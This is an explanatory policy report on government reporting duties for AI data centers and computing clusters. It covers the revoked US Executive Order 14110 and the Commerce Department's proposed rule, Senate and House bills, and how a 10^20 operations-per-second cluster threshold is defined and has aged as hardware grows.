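# Reporting Data Centers and Computing Clusters as a Way to Oversee AI

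## Why watch the hardware

In AI policy, hardware reporting is a legal duty to tell a government what machines a large computing facility has, where they are and who uses them. The duty falls on the facility's owner or the company that rents it out. The United States created such a duty in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025. Most AI rules start with the developer of a particular model instead. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Both approaches aim to identify early who can build or run very capable systems, but they can give different answers when developers change how they make models capable.

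### Operations, capacity and clusters

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. Engineers often write FLOP, for floating-point operation. A standard laptop performs about a trillion operations per second, based on Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which equates 10²⁷ operations with 30 million years of laptop time. A person doing one sum per second would need about 32,000 years to do what the laptop does in one second.

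Computing capacity is the maximum number of operations that a set of machines can perform per second. Since chips differ, analysts often state it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, bases the conversion on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, which are arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second, roughly as many as two thousand laptops. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

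Training a model means computing on data to set its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. The size of a training run is the total number of operations it takes, whereas capacity is the maximum number of operations the hardware can do per second. The largest publicly known run, which produced xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. The laptop would need 15 million years to do that many operations.

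Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer or a block of code. Producing one answer takes little computing, but OpenAI serves around a billion people. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, enough power for about 1.5 million American homes. It divides the company's computing for that year about evenly between inference and research and development, so inference would use about as much electricity as 750,000 homes.

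A computing cluster is a set of machines with networking fast enough for them to work on one task. Epoch AI, by contrast, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, with a common hardware owner or operator. The buildings may or may not share a network. One campus can therefore hold one cluster or several, and its owner can divide it among customers. The largest AI data center by capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX bought it) and has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Its machines draw 1,246 megawatts. The city of San Diego averages about 800 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

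A site's computing capacity multiplied by the time it has been running is the maximum number of operations it can have performed. At its 8-bit peak, Colossus 2 could do all of Grok 4's training in about two days. Real runs fall well short of peak and mostly use slower, more precise arithmetic, so a week or two is a better guess. Someone who knows only a cluster's size can therefore work out what its users could have done by a given date, but not what they actually did.

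### What a government can ask

A government can require companies to disclose that they have trained a model of a certain size, that they own a large cluster, or that they rent one. Cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity, would usually report the rentals, since they know who their customers are or could find out.

Different reporting rules would reveal different things about the same site. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner and OpenAI as the user of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which has about a million H100-equivalents. A rule about ownership would require Oracle to report the site, and a rule about renting would also identify OpenAI. A rule about trained models would require a report from OpenAI only if it had trained a model above the legal threshold, and that report would not have to mention Abilene. If OpenAI used the whole site to answer users or run ten thousand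 small experiments, the rule about models would require no report, even though the site is one of the largest AI facilities in the world.

Renting on this scale is normal. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and there can be an intermediary between the owner and the user. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft acquires some of its capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers.

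Another difficulty with rules about trained models is picking out the models that matter. Lawmakers have mostly used a training threshold, a number of training operations above which duties apply, which works as long as more training operations mean a more capable model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to its score, weakens that link. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 took less computing in its final training run than the older GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on improving the model after its initial training. Extra inference also weakens the link, since a model that works longer on each answer often gives better ones. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, well under the EU's threshold, that might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like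 one trained with 10²⁷. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that inference must increase by a larger factor than training is reduced, and that the gains level off. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, can give the small model much of the larger one's capability while keeping it far below the threshold, unless the law also counts the operations that went into the larger model. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that distillation is both cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning for small models, and *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports much the same for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Ord would still keep thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be ones that had a lot of training, but regulators can now infer less about a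 model's capability from the fact that it falls below the threshold.

### The argument for reporting hardware

The case for overseeing AI through its hardware goes back to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared computing hardware with the other inputs to an AI model, mainly data and algorithms, and found four properties that make hardware easier to govern.

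AI hardware is detectable because a large AI system needs tens of thousands of chips, and the buildings that house them can cover several football fields and need permits, cooling and a great deal of power. Hardware is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. An algorithm can't be withdrawn once it is public, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Hardware is quantifiable, since anyone with access can count chips and look up their specifications. Its supply chain is also very concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

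Each of these properties helps a reporting duty in a different way. Detectability means that an owner who doesn't report runs some risk of discovery, and quantifiability means that the report can contain a useful measure of computing power. Excludability helps less obviously. Except by hacking, nobody can use a chip without the holder's permission, so the holder is well placed to learn who its users are. The concentrated supply chain means that a government could check what owners declare against chipmakers' sales records. This last advantage may be temporary, since Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which chipmaking is this concentrated is already ending.

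Sastry and colleagues rested much of their case on training, and on the observation that models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. If that were the whole case, hardware reports would lose their value along with training thresholds. But the properties of the hardware do not depend on what it is running, and that suggests a more ambitious argument:

1. Advanced AI needs a great deal of computing under any training paradigm, that is, whatever the prevailing recipe for making models capable.
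2. That computing sits in a small number of large places.
3. A government can find such places and count what is in them.
4. So a report on hardware stays informative when the recipe changes.

The evidence so far supports the premise that advanced AI needs a great deal of computing. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes the shift to reinforcement learning and long inference. OpenAI released both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025, and GPT-5's final training run was the smaller of the two. Over the same year, according to Epoch AI, the company's capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. An official who tracked only training totals would have seen a decline, even though OpenAI's computing capacity had roughly tripled.

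Still, companies' buying habits are weak evidence of how much computing power a given capability requires. Distillation lets small models catch up with what large ones did earlier, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that one limit of their approach is narrow models that are dangerous but need little computing power. The premise that AI requires a lot of computing power is safest when applied to the most capable systems at any given time and to AI in very wide use.

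AI computing is much more concentrated by owner than by site. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the AI capacity that Epoch AI tracked in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The largest site at the end of 2025 had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, around 3% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI guesses were then in operation. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the more than 60 large sites on Epoch's list in July 2026, some still under construction, came to about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. The rest need not be in small sites, since the list mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and surely misses some other large ones. Still, a site-by-site reporting duty would have to cover many more sites than talk of giant data centers suggests. There would be far fewer reports to collect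 if each company had to report its total holdings instead.

Concentration might also decline. Ord points out that inference spreads across locations more easily than training does, so a shift towards inference would make data center monitoring and checks on cloud customers less effective. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. If developers also learned to spread a single training run over many sites, the premise would weaken further. This seems the most vulnerable step in the argument, because it describes how companies build now, and nothing in the nature of AI guarantees that they will keep building that way.

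Private researchers already do a fair amount of the work of finding and counting data centers, without any legal powers. Epoch AI's staff use satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and sometimes infer a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. Epoch reckons that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find. The figures also change quickly. The ranking of 6 November 2026 put Colossus 2 second at 946 megawatts, 300 fewer than in Epoch's main dataset. A government that could compel owners to answer ought to do better, at least with honest owners. It would need some way to check what the others reported, and existing rules have a poor record on this. Ansari found that the EU, the US and Britain had all relied on companies' self-reported computing figures, with no independent technical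 means of verifying them.

### Coverage, use and user

Even if all the premises hold, hardware reports are informative only in a limited sense. When the methods for building AI change, a bare hardware report still shows how many chips there are, where they are and who owns them. But most of those chips are not used by the companies people usually have in mind. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google and Meta run large fleets partly to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged early on that location and ownership reveal only so much about use, which is why they also wanted cloud providers to identify their customers.

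Three tests separate the things a government might hope to learn.

- **Coverage.** Does the duty reach the relevant hardware? A threshold can be too high, a site can be too small to notice, and an owner can fail to report.
- **Use.** Can an official tell from the report what the hardware is doing? The task a machine is running, its workload, might be training, inference, or something unrelated to AI such as a climate simulation.
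- **User.** Can the official tell who is running that workload, including when the user is a tenant, or a tenant's tenant?

A report can correctly name a data center's owner without identifying the developer that uses it. When xAI opened Colossus 1 in 2024, it both owned the site and ran its own models there. Epoch AI now lists the user as Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI. A form that named only the owner would still be correct, but it would not show that Anthropic uses the site.

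## The US duty to report large clusters

### The clause in Executive Order 14110

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) required developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security or public health, to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. It also required any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, with its location and total computing power.

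The order included a provisional definition of a large cluster, for use until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The machines had to be in a single data center, be connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. Reaching that capacity takes roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Because the definition was based on theoretical capacity, an owner would have had to report such a cluster whatever it was running, but would not have had to name its tenants.

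The order did not define possession, so it was also unclear who had to report a rented cluster. A developer that rents a whole site for several years arguably possesses the cluster, in which case both the developer and its landlord would have had to report it. Having both reports would have been useful because they would have linked the cluster's owner to its user. But the developer could just as reasonably have concluded that only the landlord had to report.

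The order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to impose the duty. It did not itself bind any company, so whether companies had to report depended on what the Commerce Department did next.

### The survey and the proposed rule

Biden had given the department 90 days. Its Bureau of Industry and Security met that deadline, issuing a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. Because the Bureau chose companies by their models rather than their hardware, it had no reason to survey one that built clusters for others and trained no large models of its own. This appears to be the only time the government collected reports under the order.

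In September the Bureau proposed a permanent system that would have reached cluster owners directly. The proposed rule, which it published in the Federal Register (2024), had four steps:

1. A company emails the Bureau if, within the next six months, it plans a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or plans to acquire, develop or come into possession of a large cluster. Notices are due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, so a notice in April covers plans up to mid-October.
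2. The Bureau replies with questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
3. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to resubmit them. If the Bureau wants something clarified, the company has seven days.
4. In each of the next seven quarters, the company either reports new plans or affirms that it has none. After seven affirmations in a row it can stop writing until it has something to report.

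A company that sent a single notice would therefore have stayed in contact with the Bureau for about two years. The six-month horizon was probably the most useful feature for hardware, because officials would have learned about a new cluster before anyone switched it on, in time to ask what it was for.

The rule was less carefully drafted for existing clusters. Biden's order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, while the rule covered anyone "coming into possession" of one. On a literal reading, a company that had owned its cluster for a year and had no plans to build another had nothing to report. But the Bureau's introduction to the rule lists companies that "have developed" large clusters among those that would have to file. A final version would have needed to settle this, because a register of only new clusters would have started with large gaps.

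The rule applied to US citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. It did not mention subsidiaries that American companies incorporate abroad, so an American company could have argued that the rule did not cover a cluster in Europe owned by a European subsidiary.

The larger problem is in the questions. The rule lists four topics that the Bureau's questions had to address:

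- activities related to training or developing dual-use foundation models, and the security around them
- who owns and holds the models' weights, or parameters, and how they protect them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to get a model to do something harmful
- other information about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

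None of the items on the list is about clusters. The cluster duty in Biden's order consisted entirely of reporting location and capacity, but the list includes neither, and the rule did not require them in the quarterly notice either. The Bureau could still have asked for them, since the list was a minimum and its last item is broad. But under the rule as written, a company that owned a cluster and developed no models would have reported that it had a cluster and then been sent questions about models. The Bureau seems to have assumed that every respondent would be a developer that owns its machines, although OpenAI and Anthropic already rented most of theirs.

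The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and described them all as "well-resourced technology companies". The range is oddly wide, since the agency had run a mandatory survey on the subject that January, but it may have kept the figure vague to protect the respondents. It estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time, which is very little for a company able to buy 50,000 advanced chips.

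Companies had more reason to worry about leaks, because a list of the country's largest clusters, together with companies' accounts of their own security, would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The law barred the Bureau from publishing the answers unless the President determined that withholding them was contrary to the national defense. The location and size of a large cluster would have been the least secret information collected, since private researchers already publish estimates of both.

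### The Defense Production Act

The Bureau's legal power to demand this information came from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to ensure American industry could supply the military. The Act lets the President require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony as needed to administer it, and it specifically mentions studies of whether the country's industrial base can support the national defense. Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, and the Bureau regularly uses it to survey industries about their production, staff, finances and supply chains.

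Critics objected that Biden was stretching a law about military supply to cover AI safety. They argued that there was no shortage of chatbots, and that a company's tests of whether its model helps amateurs make biological weapons seemed out of place in a study of industrial output. If possible future military use were enough to justify reporting, they said, the government could require permanent reporting from almost any industry without asking Congress.

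The Bureau argued in the Federal Register that makers of military aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, and that dual-use foundation models could improve all of these products. American defense companies will need the models to keep up with foreign rivals, and the Act treats the competitiveness of US industry as part of national defense. The government therefore needs to know how many companies are developing such models or have the hardware to do so, in case it has to stimulate production. It also needs to know whether the models are reliable and hard to sabotage before the military depends on them. The questions about biological weapons and hacking are relevant because the defense industry has to prepare for adversaries who use the same models.

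This answer works better for clusters than for models. Counting the machines that can train advanced AI, and noting where they are, is a way of measuring industrial capacity, as the Bureau's surveys have always done. Linking red-team results to military supply takes more steps, and critics can challenge each one. Even for clusters, though, a quarterly duty with no end date looks more like regulation than a study. The Bureau called it an "ongoing assessment". No court ruled on the question while the order was in force.

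The proposed rule had its priorities backwards, at least in terms of legal risk. Its mandatory questions were all about models, where the Bureau's authority was most open to challenge, and it left out the hardware facts that the Act most clearly allowed the Bureau to collect.

### Revocation

The public could comment on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024. The Bureau had not issued a final version when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, so the quarterly duty to report clusters never took effect.

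The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, but the government kept the power to do so. The Bureau had based its rule on Biden's order, the Defense Production Act, and a 2012 order that delegated the President's powers under the Act. As long as Congress keeps renewing the Act's temporary provisions, a later administration could send out a new survey without new legislation, and could address it to the owners of clusters.

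The answers to the January 2024 survey are still confidential because the Act, not the order, protects them. The Bureau did not disclose in the proposed rule how many companies had replied, or any totals, and there seems to be no public account of what it has done with the data since. The survey would now be of little use as an inventory of hardware, because at the growth rate Emberson measured, the world's AI computing capacity has multiplied about thirtyfold since January 2024. The best argument for quarterly reports was that a record of who has the hardware is useful only if it is kept up to date.

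### The Senate's "covered data centers"

A month before the revocation, Mitt Romney and four other senators had tried to put a duty to report hardware into statute. Their bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have required anyone who owned a "covered data center" to report it to the head of a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would also have had the power to block the release of dangerous models.

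The senators took the figure of 10²⁰ operations per second from Biden's order, which applied it only to machines that shared a fast network. Their bill applied it to any set of machines in one place, "including" those on a fast network. An owner with several separate clusters at one site, each below the limit, would apparently have had to report if their combined capacity exceeded it. The bill also covered sites that people already owned, which avoided the confusion in the Bureau's rule about existing clusters.

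However, the report only had to give the owner's name and the facility's location, not the facility's computing capacity. Reports for a site just above the threshold and for one with thirty times as much computing power, such as Colossus 2 today, would have differed only in the name and address. The owner also didn't have to name any tenants, although separate provisions would have required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers.

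The bill did have stronger penalties. Failing to comply carried a fine of up to $1 million a day, whereas refusing to answer a survey under the Defense Production Act carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The bill's definition of a covered data center, however, would have become a weakness over time. Every two years the Secretary of Commerce was to recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model, but no one had the job of reviewing the data center definition, and its limit of 10²⁰ would have stayed the same until Congress passed another law.

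The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed without a vote fifteen days later, when that Congress ended.

### State laws and the bills of 2026

Since then, American lawmakers have gone back to regulating developers. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws are about transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are companies' published accounts of how they assess and limit the dangers of their models.

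California's law, SB 53, came first, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as the inspiration for the other two. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company could own a million chips in California and have no duties under SB 53, as long as other companies did the training. Covered developers have to explain how they manage risk but do not have to list their clusters.

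In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill in Congress with similar triggers, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer mostly follow the state laws. ArcaMax reported that its revenue threshold was also $500 million.

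Obernolte then introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with Trahan among its cosponsors. The bill again starts from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer towards that total. This partly addresses the shift away from one large initial training run, but the bill does not count inference.

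The bill then sorts frontier developers by money, over the previous three years:

| Category in the July 2026 text | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

The spending test is this text's closest equivalent to a hardware trigger. It covers money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether or not the company treats the cost as an investment in its accounts. Chips for training and rented computing should both count. But the test only applies to a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Oracle could spend $50 billion on data centers for its customers without becoming a frontier developer, and neither would a company become one by running someone else's model on an enormous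 scale.

The July bill would also let an under secretary of commerce raise its thresholds, for instance because training had become cheaper, but not lower them. The under secretary would review them at least every two years. This arrangement makes sense if the worry is that ordinary companies will cross the thresholds as computing gets cheaper. It is less suitable if developers learn to make dangerous models with less training, since those models would fall below the thresholds and only Congress could change the law to cover them.

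Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and other members of Congress have made two more proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three as they stood on 4 December. All of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The comparison lists no duty that applies to someone merely for owning a large cluster. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026)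 likewise describes the SAFE AI Act's duties as applying to "frontier labs". The Trump administration has also concentrated on developers. In the spring it set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models, and its AI task force has now given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

The move away from hardware probably happened because legislators want safety plans and incident reports, and data center owners can provide little of either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that rules for frontier AI should centre on published safety frameworks, which only developers can write. The owner of a data center doesn't know, for example, how its tenant tests for biological risks. Lawmakers who do write rules for data centers now tend to focus on electricity use.

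One provision of the SAFE AI Act might revive discussion of cluster reporting. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to stay within set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the "inputs" to developing them. Computing is the easiest of those inputs to measure. To enforce a limit on it, the center would need to know how much computing each developer controls, including what it rents from others. No federal or state frontier AI law now requires anyone to report that.

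## How a cluster threshold is set and how it ages

Lawmakers who want to revive cluster reporting will probably start from Biden's figure of 10²⁰ operations per second, as the five senators did, because there is little else to copy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes his order, since revoked, as the first "living example" of a compute threshold. The amount of hardware the figure covers depends on how one counts operations, and the order did not specify most of the counting method.

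### What counts towards 10²⁰

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule filled some of the gaps in the order. The table compares the order's text in the Federal Register (2023) with the proposed rule's text in the Federal Register of September 2024.

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for training AI | 10²⁰ OP/s | more than 10²⁰ OP/s |
| Precision | not stated | not stated |
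| Sparsity | not stated | excluded |
| One multiply-accumulate | not stated | two operations |
| Networking | over 100 Gbit/s | over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location | a single data center | no condition |

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less exact, but the chip processes them faster. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so 10²⁰ operations per second corresponds to about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits and about 50,500 at 8 bits. The order named no precision. When it came out, Data Center Dynamics guessed that the White House meant 16-bit arithmetic, since AI companies usually quoted their performance that way. That guess was sensible in 2023, but according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. If capacity "for training AI" means capacity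 in the arithmetic that developers train with, half as much hardware now reaches the threshold under the same definition.

Sparsity is a shortcut that lets a chip skip multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips can run up to twice as fast if a developer first sets half of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern, and Nvidia's data sheets normally give the doubled figure. Epoch AI halves that figure because the shortcut doesn't apply to most uses. Under the order, a cautious lawyer with an H100 data sheet might have concluded that 25,000 chips were enough to trigger the duty. The Bureau ruled out that reading by excluding sparsity.

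A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and training a neural network consists mostly of this step. Chipmakers count it as two operations, and the Bureau adopted their convention. An owner who counted it as one would have needed 202,000 H100s at 16 bits to reach the threshold. The order's wording could therefore describe anything from 25,000 to 202,000 H100s, a factor of eight. The Bureau's two clarifications reduced this to a factor of two, and specifying a numerical precision would have eliminated the remaining ambiguity.

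Another option is to multiply a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 then scores almost the same at 16 bits (989 trillion × 16) as at 8 bits (1,979 trillion × 8). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) weights its measure by bit length in this way. Counting conventions still go out of date as hardware changes, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that governments regularly update both the conventions and the thresholds.

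The networking condition distinguishes a cluster from a building full of unrelated servers. Chips training a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes fast links between them as essential to training frontier systems with current techniques. Both definitions refer to machines that are "transitively connected", meaning that a chain of fast links joins any two of them, even those with no direct link. The Bureau's higher speed probably made little difference to AI companies. Servers built around the H100 typically have a 400 Gbit/s connection for each chip, while 100 Gbit/s links are common in ordinary cloud data centers, so 300 is the better dividing line. However, the Bureau didn't specify whether to measure the speed per cable, per chip or per machine. A server with eight 200 Gbit/s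 connections is below the limit if speed is measured per cable, but far above it if measured per machine.

The order also required the machines to be in a single data center, a term it did not define. The owner of two neighbouring buildings, each with 60,000 H100s, could have argued that neither building on its own reached the threshold at 16-bit precision. The Bureau dropped the condition. Under its rule, two buildings joined by a fast enough link would have counted as one cluster. Two campuses might have too, which matters if developers spread training over several sites.

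### How long a large run would take

The order paired its cluster threshold with a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A cluster with a capacity of 10²⁰ OP/s, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform that many operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

Real runs are slower, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilization is the fraction of the theoretical maximum that a run achieves, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large one. The time needed is then

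time = operations ÷ (capacity × utilization) = 10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days. A cluster a tenth of the size, with about 10,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, would need about 290 days.

A company with about 8% of the capacity that triggers a cluster report, or roughly 8,000 H100s, can cross the training threshold within a year. The order would still have required it to report the model. But if it didn't, no cluster report would have alerted the government, and catching developers who don't report is one of the main reasons for a separate duty to report hardware.

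In the order's defence, few developers would want to wait 290 days for a model, since their rivals would have moved on to better methods in the meantime. The delay would deter ordinary commercial developers from evading the order, though they have little reason to hide anyway. It would be less likely to deter a developer that cares more about secrecy than about being first. For the cluster threshold to back up the training threshold, it has to be low enough that a run on the largest unreported cluster would take impractically long, but a threshold of 10²⁰ allows a run of about a month.

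### The threshold on current chips

The H100 is no longer a good unit for measuring clusters. By January 2026, Nvidia's newer B300 generated most of the company's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A copy of Epoch AI's site data that Globaia published in September lists a CoreWeave site in Georgia with 12,750 B300s, equivalent to 32,239 H100s, so one B300 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 20,000 B300s at 8-bit precision, or about 40,000 at 16-bit precision if the B300, like the H100, runs half as fast at 16 bits.

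CoreWeave's site in southern Norway is almost exactly at the threshold. It has 20,096 B200s, a close relative of the B300, with a combined capacity of 1.005 × 10²⁰ OP/s at 8-bit precision. The machines draw 42 megawatts, and the site's total cost is about $1.6 billion by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. The site is still far from the frontier, since Colossus 2 has 29 times its capacity.

Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, in northern China, has more than ten times as many chips as the Norwegian site but would not have to be reported under the same threshold. Its 213,211 chips are H20s, a model that Nvidia slowed down to sell in China, and together they perform only about as many operations per second as 32,000 H100s. Such differences between chips are the main reason to state a threshold in operations per second rather than in chips. A threshold in megawatts would also rank Zhangbei above the Norwegian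 site, because Zhangbei draws four times as much power. But a threshold based only on operations understates how useful Zhangbei is, because the H20 has more memory than the H100, and memory matters a great deal for running large models.

### How fast clusters have outgrown it

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assembled data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted a trend to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened, and found that 16-bit performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips per system and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. So even an owner who kept the same number of chips, but regularly replaced them with the best available, would multiply its capacity by ten in about five years.

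The leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus 1, with 200,000 chips and a 16-bit capacity of 2 × 10²⁰ OP/s, twice the threshold. If the trend held, the leader by the end of 2026 would have about 10²¹. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 × 10²¹ at 16 bits, so growth has been faster. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data center has grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024. That estimate rests on only ten record-holders, and when Epoch's researchers varied the data within their margins of error, they got rates from 2.3 to 5.1. They expect no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the trend. Pilz and colleagues project a system with 2 × 10²² OP/s in 2030, two hundred times the threshold.

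The growth of the largest sites matters less to a regulator than the number of sites above the threshold. In September 2024, the month of the Bureau's proposal, Epoch AI's table of large sites shows only Colossus 1 near the threshold on a 16-bit count, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, just under the 101,000 needed. On an 8-bit count, three sites were above it. By early June 2026, there were 23 on the 16-bit count and 33 on the 8-bit count. If the sites due to open by December had all opened on time, the numbers would now be 32 and 41. At least one seems to be late, since the planned QTS site in Cedar Rapids would be the third largest in the world but is missing from Epoch AI's latest ranking. About 30 and about 40 are therefore fair estimates for the sites in that table.

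The true numbers are probably higher. Epoch AI has since expanded its list to 99 sites, but by its own estimate these hold only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The list is least complete for sites below 100 megawatts, and a cluster can now reach the threshold at less than half that size, as the Norwegian site does. However, some of these data centers hold several clusters, and a few might fall below the threshold if their owners counted each cluster separately. On an 8-bit count, between 50 and 150 clusters worldwide probably meet the threshold. A duty that at first applied to one or two exceptional machines would now cover most of the industry's large data centers.

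### Better algorithms

An old cluster also becomes more useful as training methods improve. Suppose the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year. A cluster exactly at the threshold that needed 29 days to train such a model in 2023 would need less than four days in 2026. A cluster with an eighth of the capacity could train it in 29 days in 2026, which only a reportable cluster could have done in 2023. The smaller cluster's owner would still not have to report it, because its capacity would not have changed.

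Scher and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for any limit on computing. They expect that by the time their proposed agreement took effect, models trained with the maximum permitted number of operations would be more capable, and possibly much more capable, than models trained with the same number today. Their agreement would therefore restrict both training and research into training methods.

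Whether a threshold should rise as clusters grow or fall as algorithms improve depends on the purpose of the register. A government that wants to know where the most capable systems could come from should raise the threshold as the leading clusters grow, because the users of those clusters benefit from better algorithms too. A government that worries about a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, should lower it, because achieving that ability takes less and less compute. However, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that society may adapt to a given ability, or that defenders may gain more from AI than attackers do, and either change could justify moving the threshold back up.

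### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

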